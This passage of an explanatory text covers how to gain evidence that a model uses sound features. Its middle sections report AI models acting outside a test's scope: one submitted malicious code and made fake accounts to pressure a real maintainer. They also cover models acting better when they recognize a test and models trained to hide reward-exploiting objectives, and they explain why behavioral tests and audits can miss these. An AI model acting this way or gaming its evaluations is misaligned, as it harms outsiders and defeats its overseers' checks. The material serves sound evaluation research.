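Suppose she runs 300 contrastive pairs on her classifier, and no answer changes when she swaps the markers. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the pairs are independent, the probability of no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

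$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

She can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A shortcut for this calculation, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. At a hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean that the marker changes the answer on nearly 500 of them.

The pairs also have to be independent. If she made them by editing the X-rays of 30 patients in ten ways each, and a classifier that fails on one version of an image usually fails on all of them, she has closer to 30 trials than 300. The limit on the failure rate would then be nearly 10%.

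More importantly, the limit applies only to pairs of the kind she tested. She has learned almost nothing about the image edges, or about marker styles that none of her hospitals use. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare failures. If a classifier goes wrong on one X-ray in 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such an X-ray. She would do better to work out which images might cause errors and test those.

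### A confound present in every population

Some shortcuts would go undetected no matter how many new hospitals a model was tested at. Oh and Jin return to patient positioning, which was a confound in both datasets of the COVID-19 audit, and ask what would happen if it were a confound in every population that anyone could test.

A classifier that relied on positioning would then give the same answers as one that relied on disease, on every available patient. Adding a hospital would expose the positioning classifier only if positioning did not track disease there, and by assumption the developer has no access to such a hospital. Both classifiers pass at every hospital she can add, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many she adds.

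A sick patient positioned as healthy patients are could settle the matter, because the two classifiers would disagree about him. Oh and Jin describe two ways to get such evidence. The developer can add signs of disease to an image without changing the positioning. Or she can look for a place where she has independent reason to think positioning is not linked to disease, such as a ward that positions every patient the same way.

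Both tests require knowledge that does not come from the classifier or its test scores. To alter the image, the developer has to know which changes indicate disease and which indicate positioning. Otherwise, she might add a sign of disease that also looks like a change of posture, and both classifiers would respond. To choose the ward, she has to know how it positions its patients and that nothing else there correlates with the diagnosis. A radiologist could help with both tests, but more images from the same hospitals could not.

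Perfect links between illness and an incidental feature such as patient positioning are probably rare. If one sick patient in 200 were positioned like a healthy one, an archive of 10,000 sick patients would contain about 50 such cases. A classifier that relied on positioning would miss nearly all 50, but its accuracy on sick patients would fall by only half a percentage point, so the developer would notice the problem only if she looked at those patients separately.

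Whether a feature is sound also depends on what the model is for. A model that relied on positioning would mislead a scientist studying the disease, even if it never made a wrong prediction. For the developer, positioning counts as a sound feature if it goes with the diagnosis everywhere the classifier will be used, and her patients are no worse off. The risk is that the link holds in every hospital she can test but breaks later, perhaps when one of them changes its procedure. To judge that risk, she needs to learn about the hospitals rather than her classifier.

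### When a model can recognize a test

Tests of language models can be confounded by *evaluation awareness*, in which a model's behavior depends on signs that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when those signs are present, they act as a shortcut, and every test will contain them unless testers remove them.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this situation. He describes a model by how probable it makes each action $a$, given the conversation so far $h$ and any signal $z$ that is correlated with being in a test. He writes this as $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's underlying aims or rules. The theorem makes three assumptions:

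- The evaluators observe behavior in only a finite set of possible conversations.
- The models under consideration can make their behavior depend on $z$.
- At least two of them behave identically throughout the test but differently outside it.

It concludes that no test confined to those conversations can tell the two models apart. The proof works out the probability that a test produces a particular conversation, in which the model takes the actions $a_1$, $a_2$ and so on. In simplified notation, this is

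$$Q \times \mathbb{E}_z\left[\prod_i \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i, z)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the probability of the evaluator's inputs given the model's earlier actions, $h_i$ is the conversation up to action $a_i$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is an average over the signals the test might give off. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the model, and by assumption it is the same for both models during the test. Each transcript is therefore as probable from one model as from the other, so repeating the test cannot distinguish them.

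The result depends almost entirely on the last assumption, that the two models behave identically throughout the test. If they do, it follows almost immediately that the test cannot distinguish them, whether or not they can recognize it. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the result follows directly from testing being finite. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes the assumption harder to avoid. A tester can ordinarily add situations where two models differ. But if they differ only when the signs of a test are absent, adding more tests that the models can recognize will never reveal the difference.

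His simulation shows that this doesn't require the model to understand anything. An agent crosses a grid containing deadly lava. In the tests, guardrails always line the bridge, but in use they are present only half the time. One agent avoids the lava regardless, and a second takes a risky short cut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 simulated test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%. The guardrails played the same role for the second agent as image source does for an X-ray classifier.

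Behavioral tests can still be useful despite the theorem, because many bad models fail them and a failure reveals a fault. The theorem shows that a bad model *could* pass. It assigns no probabilities, so it does not imply that a model that passes is probably deceptive. The developer's knowledge depends on whether she could easily have ended up with a bad model that passes. If she could not, she may ignore that possibility, as the father at the zoo ignores the possibility of painted mules.

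Santos-Grueiro offers some evidence that the possibility is not remote. He fine-tuned a small language model to output one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they did not, and it did so perfectly on new prompts. This shows that ordinary training methods can produce a model that behaves differently when told it is being evaluated. But he trained it to do this on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer's usual pipeline would produce such a model by accident. The behavior was also fragile. When he reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, often because it gave neither label. Testers who vary the signs of a test might therefore expose a model like this one.

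He also derives a limit on how far behavior in tests can differ from behavior in use. Let $V$ be the largest difference in the probability of any behavior between the two settings, and let $I(Z;R)$ measure how much the model's context reveals about which setting it is in. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

A context that fully reveals whether the model is being tested or used carries 0.69 nats of information, which is too much to put any limit on how behavior differs between the two. If the context carries only 0.005 nats, no behavior can be more than 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests. To lower that limit to one point, the tester would have to reduce the information a hundredfold.

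A similar limit, which is easier to apply, depends on how well an ideal observer could tell tests from real tasks. Suppose the observer were given the same inputs as the model, drawn equally from tests and real tasks, and identified them correctly 55% of the time. The rate of any behavior could then differ between tests and real tasks by at most 10 percentage points, because the model has no more information than the observer. The limit would fall to one point only if the observer were right no more than 50.5% of the time. Few tests are likely to be that realistic, and one observer's failure to spot them does not show that every observer would fail.

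### Measurements of evaluation awareness

Some of the best recent measurements follow from an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's language model Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The institute found no real-world harm.

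The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model had described the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied how common such behavior is in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They built 100 simulated hacking challenges where attacking an outsider was out of scope, and ran eight models on them several times each. They could also read the models' written reasoning.

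| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason written when it did not | Stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
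| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

(OpenAI makes the GPT models and Anthropic the others.)

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored a perfect 0% on the stress test, so an evaluator could not tell them apart by score alone, just as the developer could not tell models apart by validation. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack if one became easier. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. These stated reasons help distinguish the two, though they may not be what drives the models' behavior.

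The zeros also have the same limits as the developer's 300 clean pairs. Opus 5.5's 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If all the runs were independent, its true rate in scenarios like these would be below about 1%, but if the three attempts at a scenario usually turned out alike, the upper bound would be closer to 3%.

Järviniemi and colleagues separate two kinds of awareness because they bias the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, which would make the test too pessimistic, while one that recognizes a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, which would make the test too optimistic. GPT-6 Astra's 89% rate of the first kind of awareness makes its attack rate hard to interpret, although its attacks were out of scope even in a simulation.

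The second bias affects the apparent improvement from Mythos 5 to the later Anthropic models. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Such reasoning was much more common in the later models' runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the later models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they more often recognized the test.

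These figures measure recognition, which is not quite evaluation awareness, since a model might suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. A model might also recognize a test without writing that it has. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, but the question itself may have prompted the idea. The share of runs in which recognition affected the model's behavior could differ from both 2% and 45%.

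A simple model shows why that share matters. Suppose an unsound model attacks in 60% of the runs that it does not recognize as tests and never in those it does, while a sound model never attacks. An evaluator who starts at 70% confidence that a model is sound then sees ten runs without an attack:

| Share of runs recognized as tests | Chance that an unsound model passes all ten | Confidence after the pass |
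|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 3% | 99% |
| 90% | 54% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

At a 90% recognition rate, more runs would still help because the model would fail to recognize some of them as tests. Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes the last row, where no number of runs would help. The table assumes that the model recognizes each run independently. If it recognizes every scenario built in a certain way, ten runs of that kind belong in the last row, even if it fails to recognize many other tests.

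Asking models about their conduct seems to be a poor substitute for observing it. In another experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation, adding facts to the model's notes that showed the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, although when asked separately it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they gave that answer. Nearly all the models gave the right answer, so the question did little to separate those that would attack from the one that would not. The gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended partly on the wording, and was clear in only three models when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

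Clean results can also be hard to interpret for simpler reasons, such as a model refusing the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. But two of the models often refused to do some of the work. A refusal is not sabotage, but it gives the evaluator no evidence of what the model would have done if it had accepted the task.

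Failures are easier to interpret than passes. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated, and OpenAI has reported similar statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. A model that attacks whenever it believes its target is simulated is dangerous if it often mistakes real targets for simulated ones.

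## Interpretability as evidence of sound features

A stress test exposes a shortcut only if someone thought to include inputs on which the shortcut changes the classifier's answer. But the developer also has her classifier's weights, which determine its answer to every possible X-ray, including those from hospitals she has no data from. In principle, she could use the weights to find out which features it uses, but this is difficult because there are millions of them. *Interpretability* research tries to work out from a network's weights and internal activity how it arrives at its answers.

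Validation had a likelihood ratio of 1 because the sound classifiers and the shortcut classifiers scored alike, but they may compute their answers differently. If some internal pattern is more common in sound classifiers than in shortcut classifiers, finding it in the developer's classifier would have a likelihood ratio above 1. She could look for the pattern while the classifier processes X-rays she already has, so she would not need new labelled images.

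### Counting and nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether such patterns exist. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of up to 40 parentheses. A network could do this by counting, accepting any string with as many closing parentheses as opening ones. Or it could check nesting, which also requires that no parenthesis closes before one has opened. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$, the rules are

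$$\text{counting: } o(n) = c(n)$$

$$\text{nesting: } o(n) = c(n) \text{ and } o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

Every training string satisfied either both rules, like `(()())`, or neither, like `((()`. The rules disagree about strings such as `())(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. The team kept 1,000 such strings out of training and used them to test which rule each network had learned.

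The 270 networks had one, two or three layers and differed in seed, width and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All of them were right on at least 99% of the validation strings. Of these, 66 networks accepted all 1,000 new strings, as the counting rule does. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the new strings, but only three of these rejected them all, as the nesting rule does.

Eighteen networks classified new strings by the first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening parenthesis. They cannot have used this rule on the validation strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the finished networks suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a developer could know exactly how her classifier handles familiar X-rays and still miss a shortcut it uses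 on unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting the rule from attention

The networks were Transformers, the design behind today's language models. They contain *attention heads*, which assign each earlier symbol a weight that sets how much it contributes to the next step of the computation. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the end of each string, where the network produces its answer. In some heads, the weights separated the positions where nesting fails, meaning $o(j) < c(j)$, from those where it doesn't. The team called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

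A network that only counts has no obvious use for this information, so the team expected networks with a hierarchical head to follow the nesting rule. They usually did. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head, so lacking one was weaker evidence.

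Some of this success comes from easy comparisons. Networks with one layer never learned nesting and never had a hierarchical head, and anyone who knew the number of layers could have predicted their behavior without looking inside. Li and colleagues therefore compared the head test with predictions from the training settings alone. They measured both by AUC, here the chance that a random nesting network ranks above a random network of another kind:

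| Basis of the prediction | Networks with a mix of settings | Networks from one setting held out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last column is closer to the developer's situation. The 30 networks in each group had the same number of layers and the same weight decay. They differed only in seed and width, and width made no significant difference to behavior. Predictions from the settings were then little better than guessing, but the attention patterns were still somewhat informative.

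A second experiment comes even closer. Li and colleagues examined 79 larger Transformers that differed almost entirely in seed and had learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules fit the training sentences, but they produce different questions from a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." The pattern that indicated which rule a network had learned was a head that gave substantial weight to the main clause's auxiliary on sentences like those in training.

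The reported rates imply these counts:

| | Mostly followed the main-clause rule | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacked the head | 8 | 12 |

The head was present in 85% of the networks that mostly followed the main-clause rule and 54% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If the developer had a test this good for her X-ray classifier, a positive result would raise the probability that it was sound from 70% to 79%, and a negative one would lower it to 43%. This is stronger evidence than any amount of ordinary validation could provide, but much weaker than the stress test, which had a ratio of 9.5.

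### Heads that hinder the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads predict nesting because networks use them to check nesting. They disabled, or *ablated*, the attention patterns by making every head weight all earlier symbols equally, then measured how many of the new strings each network still rejected.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always gave more weight to the positions where nesting fails. Networks with these heads rejected fewer of the new strings after the ablation, as expected if the heads had been helping. Other heads gave more weight to those positions only when the string also ended in one, and otherwise gave more weight to the remaining positions. Networks with these heads rejected more of the new strings after the ablation, so the heads had been working against the nesting rule. Yet both types predicted nesting about equally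 well, so a head's ability to predict nesting did not show whether it helped the network apply the rule.

These results come from sorting the heads by their activity on the new strings, which a developer would not have. Some heads hindered nesting when they kept their usual pattern, but a quarter of them switched to the other pattern on the new strings. When the team sorted heads by their activity on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. In the question experiment, ablating the telltale heads changed behavior by less than one percentage point on average, although the heads were somewhat predictive of it.

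Ablation also had very different effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and how much accuracy a network lost on them was weakly correlated with its change on unfamiliar strings (0.24). So if a developer disables part of her classifier and its validation score doesn't change, that part may still matter at other hospitals.

Li and colleagues argue that an interpretation can be useful if it predicts behavior, whether or not it describes a cause. That seems right for someone who only wants to know if a network will generalize. But the prediction then depends on a correlation that someone must first establish.

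### Calibrating on models with known behavior

Li and colleagues could calculate how often their test was right because they already knew how every network behaved on the new strings. Without those strings, they would have seen that some networks had hierarchical heads and others did not, and they might have guessed that the difference mattered, but they could not have known whether the likelihood ratio was 1.6, 10 or 1.

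To calibrate a similar test, the developer would have to train many X-ray classifiers and find out which of them rely on image source. She would need X-rays for which source and pathology imply different labels, but if she had those, she could test her own classifier on them directly, without using interpretability. Although the attention test can be applied to her model without new labelled data, calibrating it on other models requires plenty.

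Calibration could still help if the developer can do it on a classifier that is easier to test. She might plant an artificial shortcut in the training data, learn what it looks like inside that classifier, and then look for the same pattern in one she cannot test as thoroughly. This assumes that the pattern means the same thing in both classifiers. There is reason to doubt that, because some heads changed their pattern on new strings, and the same visible type of head could help or hinder the rule.

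Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger networks, so scale is a further obstacle. They also knew the two competing rules in advance, whereas nobody has a list of the rules that an X-ray classifier might have learned.

### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

When researchers know how a model solves a task, they can check whether it solves a new case the same way. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. One task was to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits.

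Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from prompts that the model answers correctly. The researchers locate the part of the model's internal state that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. To check the answer to a new prompt, they copy that part of the state from the model's run on the new prompt into its runs on several old prompts, and see whether each output changes as the copied result implies it should. If the copied state has the expected effect regardless of the rest of the prompt, the model is probably using its usual mechanism and its answer to the new prompt is probably right.

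Counterfactual simulation worked well when conditions changed. Replacing dollar signs with lira signs lowered the model's accuracy on the price task from 96% to 91%. On a balanced set of right and wrong answers, counterfactual simulation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. It was the best method for 8 of the 10 changes tested. A simple classifier trained on parts of the internal state that play no causal role worked about as well as other methods on some familiar prompts, but was usually less reliable on altered ones.

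This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that causal role and predictive value did not go together, but the two teams were predicting different things. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network had learned, which a by-product of learning the rule can reveal. To predict which of one model's answers were right, as Huang and colleagues did, it helps to examine the part of the model that produces the answers.

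The difference also limits what the developer can learn from Huang and colleagues' method. It could help a doctor decide whether to accept a particular diagnosis. It might also let the developer estimate accuracy at a new hospital from unlabelled X-rays, by counting how many engage the classifier's usual mechanism. But if that mechanism is to recognize the image's source, the classifier could go on recognizing sources at the new hospital, and the check would detect nothing unusual even though the diagnoses were wrong. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks whose correct solution they knew and changing only details that did not affect it.

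### The Circuit Alignment Score

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, propose a way to rank whole models without data from the conditions in which people will use them. A *circuit* is the small part of a network that does most of the work for one kind of answer. The team extracts a circuit for each class of picture, such as dogs or guitars, in each *domain*, such as photographs or cartoons. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in another. With $c$ classes, the *Circuit Alignment Score* is

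$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}$$

The score is high if the network recognizes dogs in photographs and cartoons by the same route, and horses by a different one.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on 48 models and a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each model on three of the styles, compared its circuits across those three, and measured its accuracy on the fourth. The ranking by score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the fourth style, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the ranking by validation accuracy on the three training styles, the correlation was 0.73. On two larger collections of pictures, the correlations for the score were 0.82 and 0.79.

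They also prove a theorem about how many domains the ranking needs. Let $m$ be the true average gap between two models' scores, $\sigma$ the amount by which the gap varies from domain to domain, and $M$ the number of domains, drawn at random. The probability of putting the two models in the wrong order is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M m^2}$$

If the gap is as large as its variation, this limit is 33% with three domains and 5% with 20. If the gap is a tenth of its variation, it takes 2,000 domains to bring the limit down to 5%. The limit is usually pessimistic, so fewer domains might be enough. Also, three picture styles that happened to be available are not really a random sample.

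The theorem is only about the order of the scores. To connect scores to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume *monotonicity*, meaning that whenever one model is more accurate than another across domains, its average score is also higher. Their main evidence for this is the same correlation of 0.88, which also shows that the agreement is imperfect, and they report that most reversals occur between models of similar accuracy. The theorem therefore gives the developer little reason to trust the score beyond the correlation.

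Banerjee and colleagues prove that, if the domains overlap in content, a model with perfect accuracy everywhere must use partly shared circuits across domains. The developer needs the converse, that a model with stable circuits will be accurate elsewhere, which can be false. If patient positioning is linked to the diagnosis at all her training hospitals, a classifier that relies on positioning will use the same circuit at each hospital and could get an excellent stability score. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a high score shows stability inside the model, not that its predictions are correct.

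The choice of models is another reason for caution. The 48 models combined four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularization, a way of discouraging overfitting. The team fixed the seeds, so no two models differed only in seed. A score can rank such different models well and still carry no information about the differences between models from one pipeline. Validation accuracy also ranked these models fairly well, which it could not have done if they had all belonged to one Rashomon set, where validation accuracy is nearly equal.

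Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say their score needs far fewer domains to separate models trained by different methods than to separate models that differ only in their starting weights, and they intend it for choosing a training method. The developer could use it to choose a better pipeline, but there is no evidence yet that it would do better than picking at random among her 20 classifiers, whose gaps are probably small.

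### Explanations and unknown shortcuts

The researchers discussed so far knew what they were looking for. A developer who suspects nothing might look at explanations of her classifier's answers and hope to notice a problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well this worked with the methods of the time. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to some of the training images.

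The study tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heat maps like those in the COVID-19 audit. The second, concept methods, measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes. The third lists the training images that most influenced an answer. Heat maps and concept methods could confirm that a network relied on a visible shortcut if the user already suspected it and chose suitable images. They did much worse when the shortcut was a blurred background. None of the three reliably revealed a shortcut that the user had not thought of.

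Heat maps also produced false positives. When the team added the tag to images and gave them to networks that did not rely on it, the maps often highlighted the tag. Their average similarity to the ideal map for a network that relied only on the tag was between 0.41 and 0.81, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. A developer therefore could not safely infer from a highlighted tag that her classifier used it.

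The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants learned in advance about possible shortcuts. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
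|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasize that no explanation led people to reject the shortcut model without a warning, and that only the concept method did so with one. Their table is slightly more encouraging, because heat maps and concepts lowered the unwarned group's rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3 and left its rating of the normal model at 4. The unwarned group apparently noticed something wrong with the shortcut model, though not enough to stop its deployment.

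A reply the same year showed that explanations can contain more information than people see in them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each of three planted shortcuts in pictures of simple shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60.

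Detectors that used heat maps were right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. They often succeeded even on images that did not contain the shortcut and belonged to a class unrelated to it, where people could see nothing wrong in the heat maps. If a detector is right 80% of the time about both kinds of network, its likelihood ratio is 4, so finding no shortcut would raise the developer's confidence that the network uses sound features from 70% to 90%.

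The experiment addresses the problem of unknown shortcuts less fully than the paper's title suggests. The user may not know the shortcut, but each detector had learned from 70 networks that relied on the same shortcut it then had to find. A detector trained on stripes might miss a hospital tag. The two groups of networks also learned from different data, one set with the shortcut planted and one without. The detectors may have picked up other traces of that difference, which would be absent among 20 classifiers trained on the same X-rays. Cardozo and colleagues do show that poor results from human readers do not prove that an explanation contains nothing useful.

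### Algorithms that fit any network

A more detailed explanation can mislead in a different way. *Causal abstraction* is a common standard for showing that a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers propose a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, then change one of those states and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. If it nearly always does, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

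Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this standard is uninformative if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. Under fairly weak assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs on the inputs in question. They also found such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. With a flexible enough map, untrained language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of the checks.

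A method this flexible would let the developer find the algorithm "look for signs of lung disease" as easily in a shortcut classifier as in a sound one. Finding it would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would not be evidence that the classifier is sound, however impressive the match looked. The result might even do harm if it persuaded her to stop testing.

Most published work restricts the map to linear functions, and Sutter and colleagues' proof does not apply to those. Huang and colleagues, for example, used linear maps, and their predictions on altered prompts are independent evidence that they had found something real. But some networks seem to store information in nonlinear ways that a linear map would miss, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They did find that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as a language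 model trained, so a match with a simple map is probably informative.

Work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, shows that many algorithms can match the same network. If both "look for disease" and "look for the source" matched the developer's classifier on her validation images, she still couldn't tell which one it uses. To find out, she would need interventions or images for which the two algorithms predict different answers.

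### Blind audits

Giving investigators a model with a planted fault, without telling them what the fault is, avoids some of these problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

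This is weak evidence that looking inside the model helped. The successful teams could also search the training data, which is a different kind of access. Only one of the four teams failed, and that would be the team without access one time in four by chance.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a larger study of 56 language models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviors. An automated investigator did best with tools that needed only the models' outputs, although interpretability tools sometimes helped. On present evidence, access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better audit than skilful prompting.

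The developer would also need to know how strong the evidence from a clean audit is. If auditors find the fault in 75% of unsound models and never report one in a sound model, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise her probability that the model is sound from 70% to 90%. If they wrongly report a fault in 20% of sound models, the ratio falls to 3.2 and the probability to 88%. Audits in which every model has a planted fault cannot show how often auditors report a fault in a sound model. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than those that ordinary training produces.

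### From a faithful account to a sound feature

An account of a model is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reaches its answers. Suppose a faithful account showed the developer that her classifier relies on hazy patches at the base of the lungs. She would know that it was not one of the six that rely on image source. But she still could not conclude that it uses sound features, because that depends on whether such patches will be correlated with the disease at the hospitals that use the classifier. She could not learn this from the weights, which contain no information about future patients.

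Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject. A hospital tag in an image is an easy case. A radiologist might have to think much harder about a pattern that is common in patients too ill to stand, because it could reflect the disease, how the patients were lying or the portable machine that took the image.

Uncertainty about the account adds to uncertainty about the feature. If the developer is 95% sure that her account is faithful, and 80% sure that the feature will hold up if it is, then the probability that her classifier is sound is between 76% and 81%, depending on how likely it is to be sound if the account is wrong. Better interpretability could remove at most five points of that doubt, and she would have to learn about the hospitals to remove the rest.

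The heads that Li and colleagues studied show that an account can also be useful without being faithful. Someone who said that the networks used those heads to check nesting would often have been wrong about the mechanism but right about the behavior. For a single deployment decision, a well-calibrated correlation might help the developer more than a faithful account of a feature that nobody understands.

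When a faithful account of a model names a feature that people can recognize, it has a practical advantage over a detector that reports only "probably sound", because it gives other people something to check. If the feature is hazy patches, for example, a developer can ask a radiologist whether they mean the same thing in children, and ask a hospital whether its new scanner will make the patches harder to see.

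## Guarantees from the training process

Stress tests and interpretability help the developer judge a classifier she already has. She could instead change her pipeline so that it rarely or never produces a shortcut classifier. Her belief was unsafe because she could easily have picked one of the six classifiers that rely on image source, which could not happen if the pipeline returned only sound classifiers.

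### Balancing the data

The most direct method is to remove the correlation that makes a shortcut useful. Suppose the developer's 10,000 training images come from two collections in these numbers, so that source matches diagnosis in 94% of them:

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 4,700 | 300 |
| Healthy | 300 | 4,700 |

She could keep 300 random images of each of the four kinds. An image's source would then not predict its diagnosis, but she would lose 88% of her data. Or she could keep every image and give each of the 600 mismatched ones about 16 times as much weight in the loss as each of the others. Those 600 images would then carry half of the total weight, and a large network might memorize them.

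If she balances her validation images too, a network that relies only on source despite the balanced training data will be right about half the time, and she will discard it.

A developer can balance the data only if she knows about the shortcut, has a record of it for each image, and has some images that break the pattern. The COVID-19 datasets had no such images, so no selection or weighting could have balanced them. The developers would have needed X-rays of sick and healthy patients from the same hospitals. Balancing for source can also leave other shortcuts in place. If sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones within each collection, positioning will still predict the diagnosis.

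### Penalizing features that vary

A developer who does not know what the shortcut is may still have data from several hospitals, or *environments*. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization*, which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every environment. They split a model into a part $\Phi$ that extracts features and a part $w$ that turns the features into an answer. Training then solves

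$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

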